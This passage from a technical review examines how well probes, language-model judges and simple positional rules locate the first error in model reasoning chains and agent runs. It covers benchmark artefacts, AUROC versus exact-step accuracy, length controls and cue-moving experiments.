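Unrecoverable steps come late. Their median position is 70% of the way through the chain for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. A detector could therefore do fairly well by always pointing to a late step, and Subhnil and colleagues built a baseline that does only this. For a chain with L steps, the length rule names step

t = round(f · (L − 1))

where f is a fixed fraction. With f = 0.75, it names step 14 of a 20-step chain. The researchers chose the f that gave the most hits on other problems, counting any answer within two steps of the labelled one as a hit. That is a generous window, since even a random guess would hit about a quarter of the time in a 20-step chain.

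Their most direct competitor was a "pointer probe", trained on 8,971 of the 4B model's chains to identify the unrecoverable step. They also trained it to predict the type of failure, and in five of the ten training runs they gave rare types more weight in that part of the training. They also tested a "value probe", which predicts rollout success rates and applies the definition above to them, and a probe trained only on final answers.

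| Probe (hidden states only) | Test chains | Probe's hits | Length rule's hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer probe, 4B | 2,289 | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| Pointer probe, 4B, second set of rollouts | 818 | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| Value probe, 4B | 205–242 per run | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| Final-answer probe, 4B | 205–242 per run | 30.4% | 48.1% |
| Value probe, 8B | 2,805–2,918 per run | 42.9% | 50.3% |

The pointer probe did not beat the length rule in any of the ten runs on the 2,289 chains, though the runs are not independent because they used the same test chains. The first row shows the better of the two weightings. Its 95% interval for the difference is −2.6 to +1.4 points, which is close to a tie. But the pointer probe reads the whole chain and could have learned the length rule itself, so a tie means that training on thousands of labelled examples gave it almost no advantage over that rule.

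Averaging the five pointer probes trained with each weighting gave slightly better results. With extra weight on rare types, the ensemble beat the length rule by 2.6 points (95% interval 0.2 to 5.0). With equal weights, the lead was 1.7 points, and the interval included zero (−0.7 to 4.0). This is weak evidence that the hidden states contain information about the location beyond the chain's length, because only one of the two intervals excludes zero, and it does so narrowly.

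The value probe was the only probe tested on the 8B model, and it scored below the length rule in every run. Its estimates of the success rates were also poor, with an average error of 0.126, while predicting zero at every step would have given 0.109. Subhnil and colleagues also prove that a detector limited to the chain so far cannot always identify the unrecoverable step, because the definition depends on what happens later. This limit can't explain the pointer probe's poor results, because that probe has access to the later steps.

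Searching with rollouts worked much better. A search that tested every second step and then bisected came within two steps of the label for 80.4% of the 818 chains in the second set. But it used the same stored rollouts that produced the labels, so its score cannot be compared with a probe's.

The labelling rule may itself favour late steps. Suppose each rollout has a 2% chance of success after a fatal mistake. Eight rollouts from any later step then have a 15% chance of producing at least one success, which would make that step count as recoverable. Over six later tests, the chance of this happening at least once is 62%, and each time it moves the labelled step later. Repeating some tests with 16 rollouts reduces this effect, because a single success is then not enough.

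### Comparing steps at similar positions

A score could also drop at the unrecoverable step only because that step tends to come late in a chain. To check this, Subhnil and colleagues compared it with position-matched steps, meaning other steps in the same chain whose relative position t/(L − 1) is within 0.15 of that step's. In a 21-step chain, these are up to three steps on either side. This comparison keeps the problem the same and the position nearly the same, whereas the index-matched AUROC matches only the step number.

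| Confidence at the unrecoverable step, compared with | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All other steps of the chain | −0.021 | −0.035 |
| Position-matched steps | −0.002 | −0.005 |

Most of the drop disappears. For the 4B model, the interval for the remaining drop includes zero. For the 8B model, the remaining drop is detectable across 7,277 chains, but at half a percentage point it is far too small to locate a step in a single chain.

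Some of the matched steps come after the unrecoverable one, where confidence should also be low if the probe had detected the failure. Including them would hide part of a lasting drop in confidence, but only about half of it if the matched steps were evenly split before and after the unrecoverable step. The drop actually shrank by about 91% for the 4B model and 85% for the 8B model, so position probably explains much of that reduction.

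Relative position also beat a simple geometric score, the distance between a step's hidden state and those in correct chains for the same problem. This idea is related to Alvarez and Baheri's teacher. The distance separated the unrecoverable step from the other steps with an AUROC of 0.55 for the 4B model and 0.56 for the 8B model. Relative position, t/(L − 1), had AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.74.

### What might be hiding a signal

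Subhnil and colleagues don't conclude that hidden states lack the error's location. They tested a few probe designs on two layers of models from one family, using only hard mathematics problems. An error in how they stored positions also meant that they read many hidden states at the wrong token, up to 512 tokens before the end of the step. For about half of the chains, the reading for the final step fell in an earlier step. They did not repeat the tests with corrected positions. Since every step has at least 400 tokens, a reading should rarely be more than one step early. The two-step window would compensate for some of that error, but the probe could still have missed what the model computed at the end of the step.

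The researchers think noise in the labels matters more. In one check, labels based on eight rollouts agreed with a reference based on more rollouts 64% of the time, and labels based on 16 agreed 75% of the time. Among the chains in both of their sets of rollouts, 815 had an unrecoverable step according to the smaller set. With the larger set, 84 of these fell into a different category, mostly capability gaps. Nobody knows how high a perfect detector would score against such labels, so it's unclear how far the pointer probe's 46% is from the best possible score. Relabelling a few hundred test chains with 128 rollouts per step would give a better estimate of that distance. It would also show whether the length rule does as well when fewer of the late successes are luck.

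## Comparisons with rules that never read the text

Using only the number of steps, the fitted length rule located unrecoverable steps about as well as a probe trained on thousands of labelled chains. Researchers can run a similar check on almost any benchmark, because a rule that ignores the text needs only each chain's length and the position of its labelled step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) proposes a standard version of this check and applies it to 14 datasets from five benchmarks. Ten of the 14 come from tool-using agents, where position can matter far more than in mathematics.

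### The audit, with a small example

For a chain with n steps numbered from 0, always-first names step 0, always-middle names step round((n − 1)/2), and always-last names step n − 1. Uniform guessing picks a step at random, so its expected accuracy is the average of 1/n over the chains. The audit uses only chains with an error, and it has four parts:

1. Score the three rules and uniform guessing.
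2. Choose the best of the three rules on a random half of the chains and score it on the other half. Repeat this for many random splits and average the results.
3. Subtract the rule's accuracy from the detector's. This difference is the detector's gain over position. Report it with an interval, found by resampling the chains, and with a paired test on the same chains.
4. When testing several detectors or datasets, correct for the number of tests.

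Suppose there are 20 chains of five steps, with first errors at these steps:

| First error at step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half (10 chains) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Second half (10 chains) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Always-last is the best rule on the first half, with 4 hits, but it gets 2 on the second. Always-middle is the best rule on the second half and gets 3 hits on the first. Scoring each rule on the half not used to choose it gives an average accuracy of 25%. Choosing and scoring a rule on all 20 chains would give 30%, which overstates the rule's accuracy and understates the detector's gain over it. Uniform guessing gets 20%.

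Suppose a detector is right on 11 of the 20 chains (55%), a gain of 30 points. The paired test compares it with always-last, which is right on 6. Suppose also that the detector alone is right on 8 chains and the rule alone on 3. If the two were equally good, each of these 11 chains would be equally likely to favor either one, and the chance of at least 8 favoring the detector would be 11%. The 95% interval for the detector's 25-point lead over always-last runs from about −6 to +56 points, so the lead could be due to chance even though the detector is nearly twice as accurate.

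With many tests, some results will look significant by chance. Naagarajan and Streif use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep the share of false positives among the accepted results below a chosen level, here 5%. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the first k results. With 30 tests, a result needs a p-value of at most about 0.0017 to pass alone, but six can pass together if the largest of their p-values is at most 0.01.

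### Where always-last is usually right

Five of the datasets come from SILENT-Bench, which the researchers built from runs of agents serving simulated airline and retail customers. Who&When contains failed runs from both hand-built and algorithm-generated multi-agent systems. TRAIL contains agent runs in which people marked the errors.

| Failed runs | Number | Best of the three rules | Uniform guessing |
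|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Llama 8B | 110 | 96.4% | 30.9% |
| Airline, Llama 8B | 34 | 88.4% | 50.2% |
| Airline, Llama 70B | 39 | 66.6% | 13.8% |
| Airline, Gemma 27B | 27 | 40.0% | 10.6% |
| Airline, Qwen 7B | 47 | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Who&When, hand-built | 58 | 10.6% | 4.2% |
| Who&When, generated | 126 | 14.1% | 12.0% |
| TRAIL, information retrieval | 113 | 13.4% | 5.7% |
| TRAIL, software | 30 | 0.0% | 3.4% |

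In the first three rows, the agents mostly gave up, and always-last is right 67% to 96% of the time. Uniform guessing reaches 50% in the second row because 14 of the 34 runs have only one step, so every rule gets them right. On the tenth agent dataset, which consists of coding tasks, always-middle is right about 5% of the time, which is still 3.3 times the rate expected by chance.

The labelling rule explains most of always-last's success. To find the step that decided a failure, Naagarajan and Streif replay the run and check at each point whether the correct database changes could still produce the required result. The decisive step is the first one after which they can't. The unrecoverable step is similar, but it is found with rollouts, which test whether the model would succeed rather than whether success is still possible. If an agent simply stops, success is still possible, so the run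 has no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif label those runs at the point where the agent handed the customer to a person or last used a tool, which is at or near the end.

In a larger set of 596 failures, replay confirmed a decisive step in 66 (11.1%). The share was 36.4% for airline tasks and 2.3% for retail. On 38 failures with a confirmed step, the best positional rule was right 44.2% of the time (95% interval 28.9% to 60.5%), compared with 42.5% for uniform guessing. The rule no longer had its large advantage, but the runs were too few and too short to exclude a moderate one.

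A detector that reads the run can also do worse than always-last. The researchers asked the language model Mistral Small 24B to name the decisive step in the Llama 8B airline runs, and it was right on 41%. When they told it that the labeled step for an agent that gives up is the point where it gives up, its accuracy rose to 85%, close to always-last's 88%. Most of its earlier errors on these runs came from using a different definition of the decisive step. On the Llama 70B runs, the same instruction raised its accuracy from 5% to 31%, still far below always-last's 67%.

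Errors can cluster near the end for reasons other than give-up labels. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined Who&When Pro, a dataset of runs that each have an error deliberately inserted at one step. They tested a rule that always names either the last step or the second-to-last, with the choice made separately for each agent system on other tasks. The rule was right on 51.4% of 6,257 text runs. It was right on 78.8% of the runs from MathChat but only 2 of the 311 from ALFAgent.

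On the benchmark's video tasks, always naming the last step as the first error was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 59.8% for GPT-4.1, averaged over two agent systems. For one of these systems, with 168 runs, GPT-4.1 found 27 errors that the last-step rule missed and missed 39 that the rule found. Its gain over the rule was therefore (27 − 39)/168, or −7.1 points. But GPT-4.1 found 60% of the errors that the rule missed, so it clearly had information that the rule lacked. Reporting both counts preserves this evidence, which the negative gain alone would hide.

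### Where always-first is usually right

Errors can also cluster at the start. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (Bansal and Balaji, 2026) recorded agents working on scientific tasks, such as designing an alloy or looking up a drug's properties. In the 116 runs with at least one error, always-first found the first error 68.1% of the time and always-last never did.

The reported accuracy of about 7% for random guessing is probably too low. The 116 runs appear to be the 31.2% of 372 commercial-model runs that had an error. Those 372 runs have about 1,540 steps in total, so the 116 can't average more than about 11 steps, even if every other run had only one step. Random guessing should therefore be right at least 9% of the time. Always choosing the first step is still far more accurate.

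The software that ran the agents partly causes this pattern. It records an error when a tool fails or times out, and an agent's first substantive action is usually a tool call, so step 0 is often the first step where it could record one. Bansal and Balaji acknowledge this. They also suggest that monitoring the first tool calls could prevent most failures, but that doesn't follow, because many runs recover from these errors. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 2.5 errors per run and still succeeded on 83.9% of the tasks, according to a language-model judge.

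### Mathematical solutions

On the remaining four datasets, which are the erroneous chains in ProcessBench, the best of the three rules is only about 1.1 times as accurate as uniform guessing. Naagarajan and Streif also asked two language models to name the first wrong step in 200 chains from each dataset.

| Problems | Uniform guessing | Best of the three rules | Best wider rule | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral Small 24B |
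|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 20.8% | 19.1% | 27.6% | 52.0% | 48.5% |
| MATH | 18.1% | 22.7% | 26.1% | 38.0% | 33.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 13.6% | 17.0% | 22.1% | 32.0% | 27.5% |
| Omni-MATH | 13.8% | 15.7% | 24.1% | 33.0% | 32.0% |

The audit covers 30 pairings of a method with a dataset. In eight, the method's gain is positive and its interval excludes zero, and six of these survive the correction. Those six are Qwen as a judge on all four ProcessBench datasets and Mistral as a judge on GSM8K and MATH. This is good evidence that even small judges use the content of a solution to locate errors. The test doesn't measure false alarms, because it leaves out correct chains.

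None of the methods that the researchers ran on agent data passed. They couldn't run several published systems, so they compared those systems' reported accuracies on Who&When with the accuracies of the positional rules. Six of the ten reported results clearly beat the positional rules. The best, from RAFFLES, was 51.6% on the generated runs, where the always-first rule gets 15.9%. On the hand-built runs, the best result in the Who&When paper itself was 8.6%, below the always-last rule's 12.1%.

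The three rules are easy to beat on mathematics, because first errors are most common at steps 1 and 2, and few chains are short enough for one of the rules to name those steps. The researchers therefore tried two wider rules. One always names the step number that was most often right on the other half of the data. The other names the most common error step among chains of the same length. The "best wider rule" column gives the better result of the two, which is between 1.3 and 1.7 times chance, so position is more informative on ProcessBench than the ratio of 1.1 suggests.

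Both judges still beat the wider rules, by 5 to 24 points. The researchers didn't repeat their significance tests against these rules, so some of the six results might not be significant. On the generated Who&When runs, always naming the second step is right 26.0% of the time, slightly above the best result the benchmark's creators reported, 25.4%. The rule based on length is right 20.0% of the time.

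### Why step number can still give a high AUROC

These weak results for positional rules are consistent with the earlier made-up example. Step number alone reached a pooled AUROC of 0.83 there, but naming any fixed step is right in only one of the four chains, which is the chance level.

The gap between exact-step accuracy and AUROC grows with chain length. Suppose every chain has n steps and the first error is equally likely to be at each of them. Any fixed-step rule is then right with probability 1/n. With cumulative labels, using the step number as the score gives a pooled AUROC of 5/6 (about 0.83) for any n of at least 2. In 20-step chains, position alone therefore gives 5% exact-step accuracy but an AUROC of 0.83. A positional rule has high exact-step accuracy only if first errors cluster at a predictable step, whereas a high AUROC only requires wrong steps to come later than correct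 ones on the whole. Cumulative labels produce that order within every chain. With first-error-only labels, the AUROC falls towards 2/3 as chains get longer, which is still above the chance level of 0.5.

The two measures can also rank datasets in opposite orders. For example, suppose a dataset has three chains of four steps, and two go wrong at the first step and one at the last. Always-first is right on two of the three, much better than any rule in the earlier example. But step number has an AUROC of only 18/27, or 0.67, under cumulative labels, because two chains are wrong from the start.

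Real data show the same contrast. In the CROP experiments, a classifier using position, length and symbol counts had a step AUROC of 0.71 on ProcessBench, where the three positional rules barely beat chance. A detector with a high AUROC on ProcessBench, such as Alvarez and Baheri's student, may therefore still owe much of that score to position, even though the positional rules do poorly. A detector's AUROC needs to be compared with the AUROC of step number alone, and its exact-step accuracy with that of a positional rule.

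Xu and Gao also found that the choice of metric had a similar effect on Aegis, a benchmark for identifying which agents in a conversation were at fault. Blaming every agent gave an F1 of 49.2, pooled over all agents, compared with 50.0 for GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of conversations, compared with 1.5% for blaming every agent.

### Controlling for length

Length is a particularly strong cue when a detector has to decide whether a whole run failed. Naagarajan and Streif's detector measures how far the agent's hidden state at each step lies from the average in successful runs. It uses the largest distance as the run's score, so longer runs have more chances to get a high score, just as longer chains have more chances of a false alarm.

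They tested it on 660 airline and retail runs, of which 64 succeeded. The table gives the AUROC for detecting failed runs.

| Score | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Distance of text from successful runs | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Distance of hidden states | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |

Failed airline runs tend to have longer transcripts than successful ones, but failed retail runs have slightly shorter ones. A rule that treats long transcripts as suspicious therefore does a little worse than chance on retail, so the researchers fit each length baseline separately for airline and retail.

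The hidden-state detector beats transcript length by 0.147 (paired test, p < 0.001). It beats step count by only 0.071 overall and by 0.014 on airline runs. None of the three tests planned in advance compares the detector with step count, although step count is the strongest structural baseline. There is little evidence that reading hidden states works better than counting steps on airline tasks, but the difference on retail tasks is much larger.

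Transcript length can also predict errors better than hidden states in mathematics. The researchers used each to predict wrong final answers on GSM8K, where the agents could use a calculator. Length had the higher AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B (0.76 against 0.65) and Mistral Small 24B (0.68 against 0.63). Hidden-state distance was better for Qwen2.5 7B (0.73 against 0.58) and Qwen2.5 32B (0.81 against 0.67).

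Researchers can also use regression to remove the effect of length from a detector's scores. They fit a line that predicts each score from the logarithm of the run's length, subtract the prediction, and calculate AUROC from what remains. This lowers the hidden-state detector's AUROC from 0.787 to 0.679. Subhnil and colleagues made a similar adjustment for five variables, including length and problem difficulty, when testing their confidence probe, which predicts whether a whole chain ends in the right answer. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.814 to 0.729 for the 4B model and from 0.809 to 0.722 for the 8B model.

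Regressing scores on length can also remove real signal. Failure can make a run longer, for instance when an agent keeps retrying, and the scores of a detector that correctly recognises failure will then correlate with length. Suppose two successful runs have 2 and 4 steps, two failed runs have 4 and 8, and a perfect detector scores the successes 0 and the failures 1. A line fitted to the scores against the logarithm of length predicts 0 and 0.5 for the successes and 0.5 and 1 for the failures. Subtracting these predictions leaves 0 and −0.5 for the successes and 0.5 and 0 for the failures. The detector's AUROC falls from 1 to 0.875, even though it never used length.

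Regression can also remove too little. A straight line doesn't capture a curved relationship, and Naagarajan and Streif fitted one line to all their runs even though the effect of length differs between airline and retail. They also removed the effect of transcript length but not that of step count. The figure of 0.679 could therefore be too low or too high as an estimate of how well the detector performs without relying on length.

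*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) instead reports how much the AUROC of a baseline model increases when hidden states are added to it. With length as the baseline, the perfect detector in the four-run example adds 0.125, because length alone has an AUROC of 0.875 and the two together have an AUROC of 1. Even a perfect detector adds little here because length already ranks those runs well. The increase is the more useful figure for deciding whether a detector is worth running, since the length of a finished run is easy to measure. For a detector that has to raise an alarm during a run, the fair baseline is the number of steps so far, because nobody knows the final length yet.

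### Alerts when failures are rare

A detector that beats these baselines can still produce mostly false alarms when few runs fail. Naagarajan and Streif combined hidden-state distance, text distance and tool errors into one score. With the threshold set to flag 10% of successful runs, the detector caught 63.2% of the failures. About 98% of its alerts were correct, but 144 of the 165 test runs had failed, a far higher rate than anyone would tolerate in a working system.

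| Share of runs that fail | Precision when flagging 10% of successes | Precision when flagging 5% of successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.10 |

If 1% of 10,000 runs fail, the first threshold catches about 63 of the 100 failures and also flags 990 successful runs. The stricter threshold halves the false alarms but still catches about 58 failures. Flagging runs at random would give a precision of 0.01, so the detector is still much better than chance. The researchers recommend using it to decide which runs a person should review first.

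## Experiments that change what the detector sees

If always guessing the last step is as accurate as using a detector, then position is a cue in that dataset, meaning something that predicts the label without any check of the reasoning. But the detector may not use the cue, since it could reach the same accuracy by reading the text. To find out, researchers can change the cue, leave the error where it is, and see whether the detector's answers change.

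A baseline that fails is also weak evidence. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows this with a dataset of sentence pairs, in which a model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In one version, each sentence contained an added code word, and the two words gave away the answer only in combination. A model that saw both sentences could then get every answer right without understanding either, but a model that saw only one couldn't use the code words. The original data had a milder form of the problem. A classifier that saw only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. Adding a single noun from the first sentence, which would be useless to a human reader, was enough to solve 15% of the examples that this classifier had missed. Similarly, the weak results of positional rules on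 ProcessBench don't rule out other cues there.

### Four tests of a benchmark score

Xu and Gao propose four tests for benchmarks that ask which step or agent caused a failure:

- **Input restriction:** give a simple predictor only part of the input, such as the text of one step, and measure how often it finds the labelled step.
- **Cue following:** move or reword a cue without moving the error, and see whether the judge's answers change.
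- **Residual accuracy:** score the judge only on the cases that the simple predictor gets wrong.
- **Aggregation:** recalculate a comparison with a different mix of cases or a different metric, and see whether the ranking stays the same.

The first two tests used 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games about finding and moving household objects. The runs come from Who&When Pro, a dataset of runs with inserted errors. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the dataset's creators started with successful runs and kept an altered run only if the inserted error made it fail, so the cause of each failure is known. They inserted each error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, then let the agent continue.

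### Two cues in the inserted errors

Xu and Gao restricted the detector's input by training a classifier on the words and word pairs in each step. It scores each step without seeing the task or any other step, then picks the one with the highest score. On tasks outside its training data, it found the error in all 311 runs, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8%. The classifier needs only the agent's written reasoning, and its accuracy falls to 21.2% without that text. It also found 95.2% of the errors in 3,276 runs of another system, smolagents.

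In one ALFAgent run, the agent notes that a drawer is empty and the book it wants isn't there. At the next step, it claims that the book "has been accounted for" and goes to put it on the sofa. A reader needs the earlier step to see that this is false, but the classifier picks the right step without it. The classifier gives the most weight to common words such as "already", "can" and "keeps", which may reflect how a model writes when instructed to make a mistake. Other errors are obvious from a single step, as when the agent argues that a CD will do instead of a cellphone. Xu and Gao say their tests can't separate whether the classifier relies on such wording or on errors that are visible in a single step.

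The position where the reasoning stops is another cue. ALFAgent's steps after the inserted error contain actions but no reasoning, so always choosing the last step with reasoning is right in 310 of the 311 runs. A classifier whose only input is whether a given step has reasoning finds just 8.4% of the errors, because that input doesn't show which step with reasoning is the last. Testing only that classifier would miss a nearly perfect cue.

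### Moving the cue

To test whether judges use this cue, the researchers had DeepSeek V4 Pro write a sentence of task-related reasoning for every empty step after the error. The last step with reasoning was then step 30, the end of the run, but the error had not moved. In another version, they added the same generic sentence to each of those steps. They tested several judges without fine-tuning them, and fine-tuned two small models on the labels, with two training runs each. The table shows how often each judge named the right step.

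| Judge | Original runs | Generic sentence added | Task-related reasoning added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 54.7% | 48.2% |
| o3 | 56.3% | 60.8% | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.4% | 50.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7%, 99.7% | 86.5%, 98.4% | 64.0%, 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 100%, 99.7% | 70.4%, 40.5% | 2.3%, 0.6% |

With task-related reasoning added, the fine-tuned judges lost 31 to 99 points, while the others lost at most 9. Distraction by the new text, which could lower scores even if the judges weren't using the cue, probably explains little of the larger losses, because the word classifier, which can't detect where the reasoning stops, lost only 9 points. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 41 points higher than GPT-4.1 on the original runs but was almost never right once the cue had moved.

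The fine-tuned judges rarely followed the cue to its new position. At most 26 of the 310 previously correct answers moved to step 30, and the smaller model often chose step 29 instead. Counting only the answers that moved to step 30 would have suggested that the cue had no effect on the judges, so a test must also measure the loss of accuracy. As a further control, the researchers added the generic sentence to every step before the error, which leaves the end of the reasoning in place. This did not reduce the fine-tuned models' accuracy, though the researchers tested only one training run per model.

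Even with the task-related text, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B was 17 to 22 points more accurate than the original model, so it had evidently learned something besides where the reasoning stops. That could be the wording the classifier uses. Its remaining lead therefore isn't good evidence that it checks the steps.

### Rewording the error

Xu and Gao also tested the wording cue by having DeepSeek V4 Pro paraphrase the reasoning at the error step. As a control, they paraphrased the step before it, which left out the 26 runs whose error is at the first step. Paraphrasing the error step raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 1.4 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 0.4, and the control lowered each by less than 2 points. All four confidence intervals include zero.

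This suggests that the two judges don't depend on the exact wording, but the test is weak because the paraphrases kept most of the cue. Without retraining, the word classifier still found 273 of the 285 errors, so a judge that relied on the same words could also have kept its accuracy.

A breakdown by type of error gives better evidence about whether GPT-4.1 relies on telltale phrases. In 53 runs, the reasoning at the error step mentions repetition, usually starting with the words "Repetitive loop". GPT-4.1 found only 15% of the errors in these runs, compared with 68% in the other runs, although a judge that looked for telltale phrases should do well on them. It does use the reasoning in some way, because its accuracy fell to 15.1% when the researchers removed all of it.

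Residual accuracy can't be measured on ALFAgent because the word classifier makes no mistakes, which leaves no cases on which to score the judges. Even a perfect score on these runs can't show that a judge compares steps.

### Inserted and natural errors

The test set of AFTraj, another benchmark in the audit, has 163 failed runs, 108 with inserted errors and 55 with natural errors that agents made themselves. A detector reads each run turn by turn, and its answer is the turn it names in its first alarm. Unlike ProcessBench's F1, the score ignores false alarms on error-free runs. The word classifier sees only the current turn, while the other detectors see every turn so far.

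| Detector | Inserted | Natural | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| Probe on Qwen3-8B | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-8B as a judge | 38.0% | 58.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |

The word classifier and GPT-4.1 are each right on 82 runs, but they are both right on only 36. GPT-4.1 is right on 46 of the 81 runs that the classifier misses, a residual accuracy of 56.8%, so it has information that the classifier lacks.

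They tie only because about two thirds of the errors are inserted. If inserted and natural errors counted equally, GPT-4.1 would lead by about 8.5 points. Which detector comes first also depends on the mix. The probe beats DeepSeek V4 Pro only if more than 63.0% of the errors are inserted, and the actual share is 66.3%. The 95% interval for the 63.0% threshold is 38.1% to 92.0%, so the test can't reliably rank the two.

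Some of the difference between inserted and natural errors may come from the type of task. The test set covers coding, mathematics and agentic tasks. Every coding failure has an inserted error, while most agentic failures have natural ones. On the 68 agentic failures, the word classifier's advantage on inserted errors shrinks from 45.7 points to 12.5, and the interval includes zero. The training data could also have favoured inserted errors, since it had 421 runs with an inserted error and 217 with a natural one.

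Xu and Gao used 468 agentic failures and trained separate classifiers for inserted and natural errors. They compared a word classifier with a structure classifier, which sees only a turn's role, position, length and formatting. On inserted errors, the word classifier was right 64.2% of the time and the structure classifier 44.6%. On natural errors, the word classifier was right 58.1% of the time and the structure classifier 63.1%. Words therefore add information beyond structure only for inserted errors. But the structure classifier's accuracy on natural errors shows that they have cues of their own, so replacing inserted errors with natural ones wouldn't by itself prevent detectors from using shortcuts on a benchmark.

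### What this means for benchmarks with inserted errors

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) inserted errors into reasoning chains because its test of human readers required known error locations and natural errors are hard to control. The researchers checked by hand that each altered chain contained exactly one intended error. This check makes the labels reliable, but the inserted errors may still differ from a model's own mistakes.

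A benchmark of this kind partly measures how well a detector recognises the way the errors were made. This matters most for detectors trained on errors from the same procedure, since they can learn the traces it leaves. Results for judges without such training are more trustworthy, and on ALFAgent they changed little when the cue moved. Before releasing a benchmark, its designers could run a word classifier on single steps and check for gaps like the missing reasoning in ALFAgent. They could also report accuracy separately for inserted and natural errors.

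The difference between inserted errors and a model's own errors also matters for training. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) compares how models respond to each. It cuts off a reasoning chain just after the first error, then checks whether the model recognises the error in the next step and corrects it in the step after that.

### Giving the judge a worked solution

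Changing the input can also show why a judge fails. A judge that misses an error may be unable to solve the problem, or it may be able to solve it but not find where the chain goes wrong. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave six models the reference solution so that they no longer had to solve the problem. In another condition, each model first used the reference to correct the student's solution with as few changes as possible, then received this corrected version when looking for the error.

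For the shop chain, a reference solution might be 4 × 12 + 3 × 15 = 93 and 93 − 20 = 73. The judge would still have to match these two lines to the student's six steps. A corrected version would have the same six steps but change 35 pencils to 45 in step 1, so the first difference from the student's version would mark the error.

The researchers used 1,002 wrong solutions to grade-school problems and 2,077 wrong solutions to competition problems from PRM800K. The table shows exact-step accuracy for five of the models when given no additional solution, the reference solution, or the corrected version.

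| Model | Grade-school problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5% / 49.5% / 61.3% | 19.6% / 24.1% / 33.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9% / 62.4% / 64.8% | 24.1% / 39.5% / 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% / 63.6% / 64.6% | 39.3% / 43.7% / 49.4% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9% / 64.1% / 63.7% | 42.5% / 49.7% / 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 45.0% / 30.4% / 19.1% | 21.9% / 28.5% / 21.5% |

Random guessing gets 18.3% on the grade-school problems and 9.5% on the competition problems. The reference solution helped most models, but even the best of them missed over a third of the grade-school errors and half of the competition errors, so trouble solving the problem can't be the only reason for their mistakes. For each model, solving a problem was also only weakly correlated with finding the error in it (below 0.14). These models are from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current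 ones.

The gain from the corrected version is harder to interpret. Srivatsa and colleagues attribute it to the closer match between the two solutions. But a model that corrects a solution correctly has already found the mistake, and this condition gives it an extra pass over the problem. The study doesn't include a useful baseline, a program that returns the first step where the two versions differ.

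Corrections can also mislead a detector. Qwen2.5-Math often left the first error in place and added false deductions later to reach the reference answer. In a manual check, about 70% of its corrections were right, compared with at least 93% for each of the other models. When given its own corrections, it did barely better than random guessing on the grade-school problems, although it could solve 83% of them.

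### Giving the judge the right answer

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* tests a smaller hint, the correct final answer without any working. Three models wrote 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions. 130 solutions had no error, 83 had an error and a wrong answer, and 24 had an error but the right answer. Eight models, including one of the three writers, judged the solutions. The judges first saw only the question and the solution. In another condition, they also saw the correct answer and a warning that a solution can reach it through faulty reasoning.

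When the judges were given the answer, their mean balanced accuracy for whether a solution contains an error rose from 0.637 to 0.796, and the share of erroneous solutions in which they found the exact step rose from 26.1% to 37.9%. But much of the improvement in detection required no checking of the reasoning. The share of solutions they flagged rose by 29.9 percentage points among those with a wrong answer, but fell by 8.3 points among those with an error and a right answer (interval for the change −19.6 to +3.0). A rule that flags every solution with a wrong answer would have a balanced accuracy of 0.888, higher than the judges' average, but would not locate any errors.

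The 24 solutions with right answers are too few for a precise estimate, and they differ from the others in more than their answers. Eight of their errors occurred while the model was exploring an idea or were later repaired, and only two undermined the argument for the answer. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which they kept each solution the same and changed only the answer they gave the judges.

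Seven of the judges were given 82 solutions with a wrong answer and told that this answer was correct. The share of solutions they flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they were given no answer. In 177 cases, a judge had located the error exactly without being given an answer. Judges accepted the solution in 2 of these cases when given the true answer, and in 98 when given the false one.

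The researchers also gave the judges a wrong answer for 50 error-free solutions. The share flagged rose by 58 percentage points, and in 82.9% of the newly flagged cases the judge blamed a step before the conclusion. The judges apparently found fault with sound steps because the solution didn't end on the answer they had been given.

This experiment isolates the effect of agreement between the supplied answer and the solution's conclusion. A judge can reasonably rely on that agreement when the supplied answer is reliable, but its score then no longer measures only how well it checks reasoning. Supplied answers can also be wrong by accident. The researchers closely reviewed 99 questions and considered the reference answer incorrect or physically flawed in 16 of them.

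### Hiding the later steps

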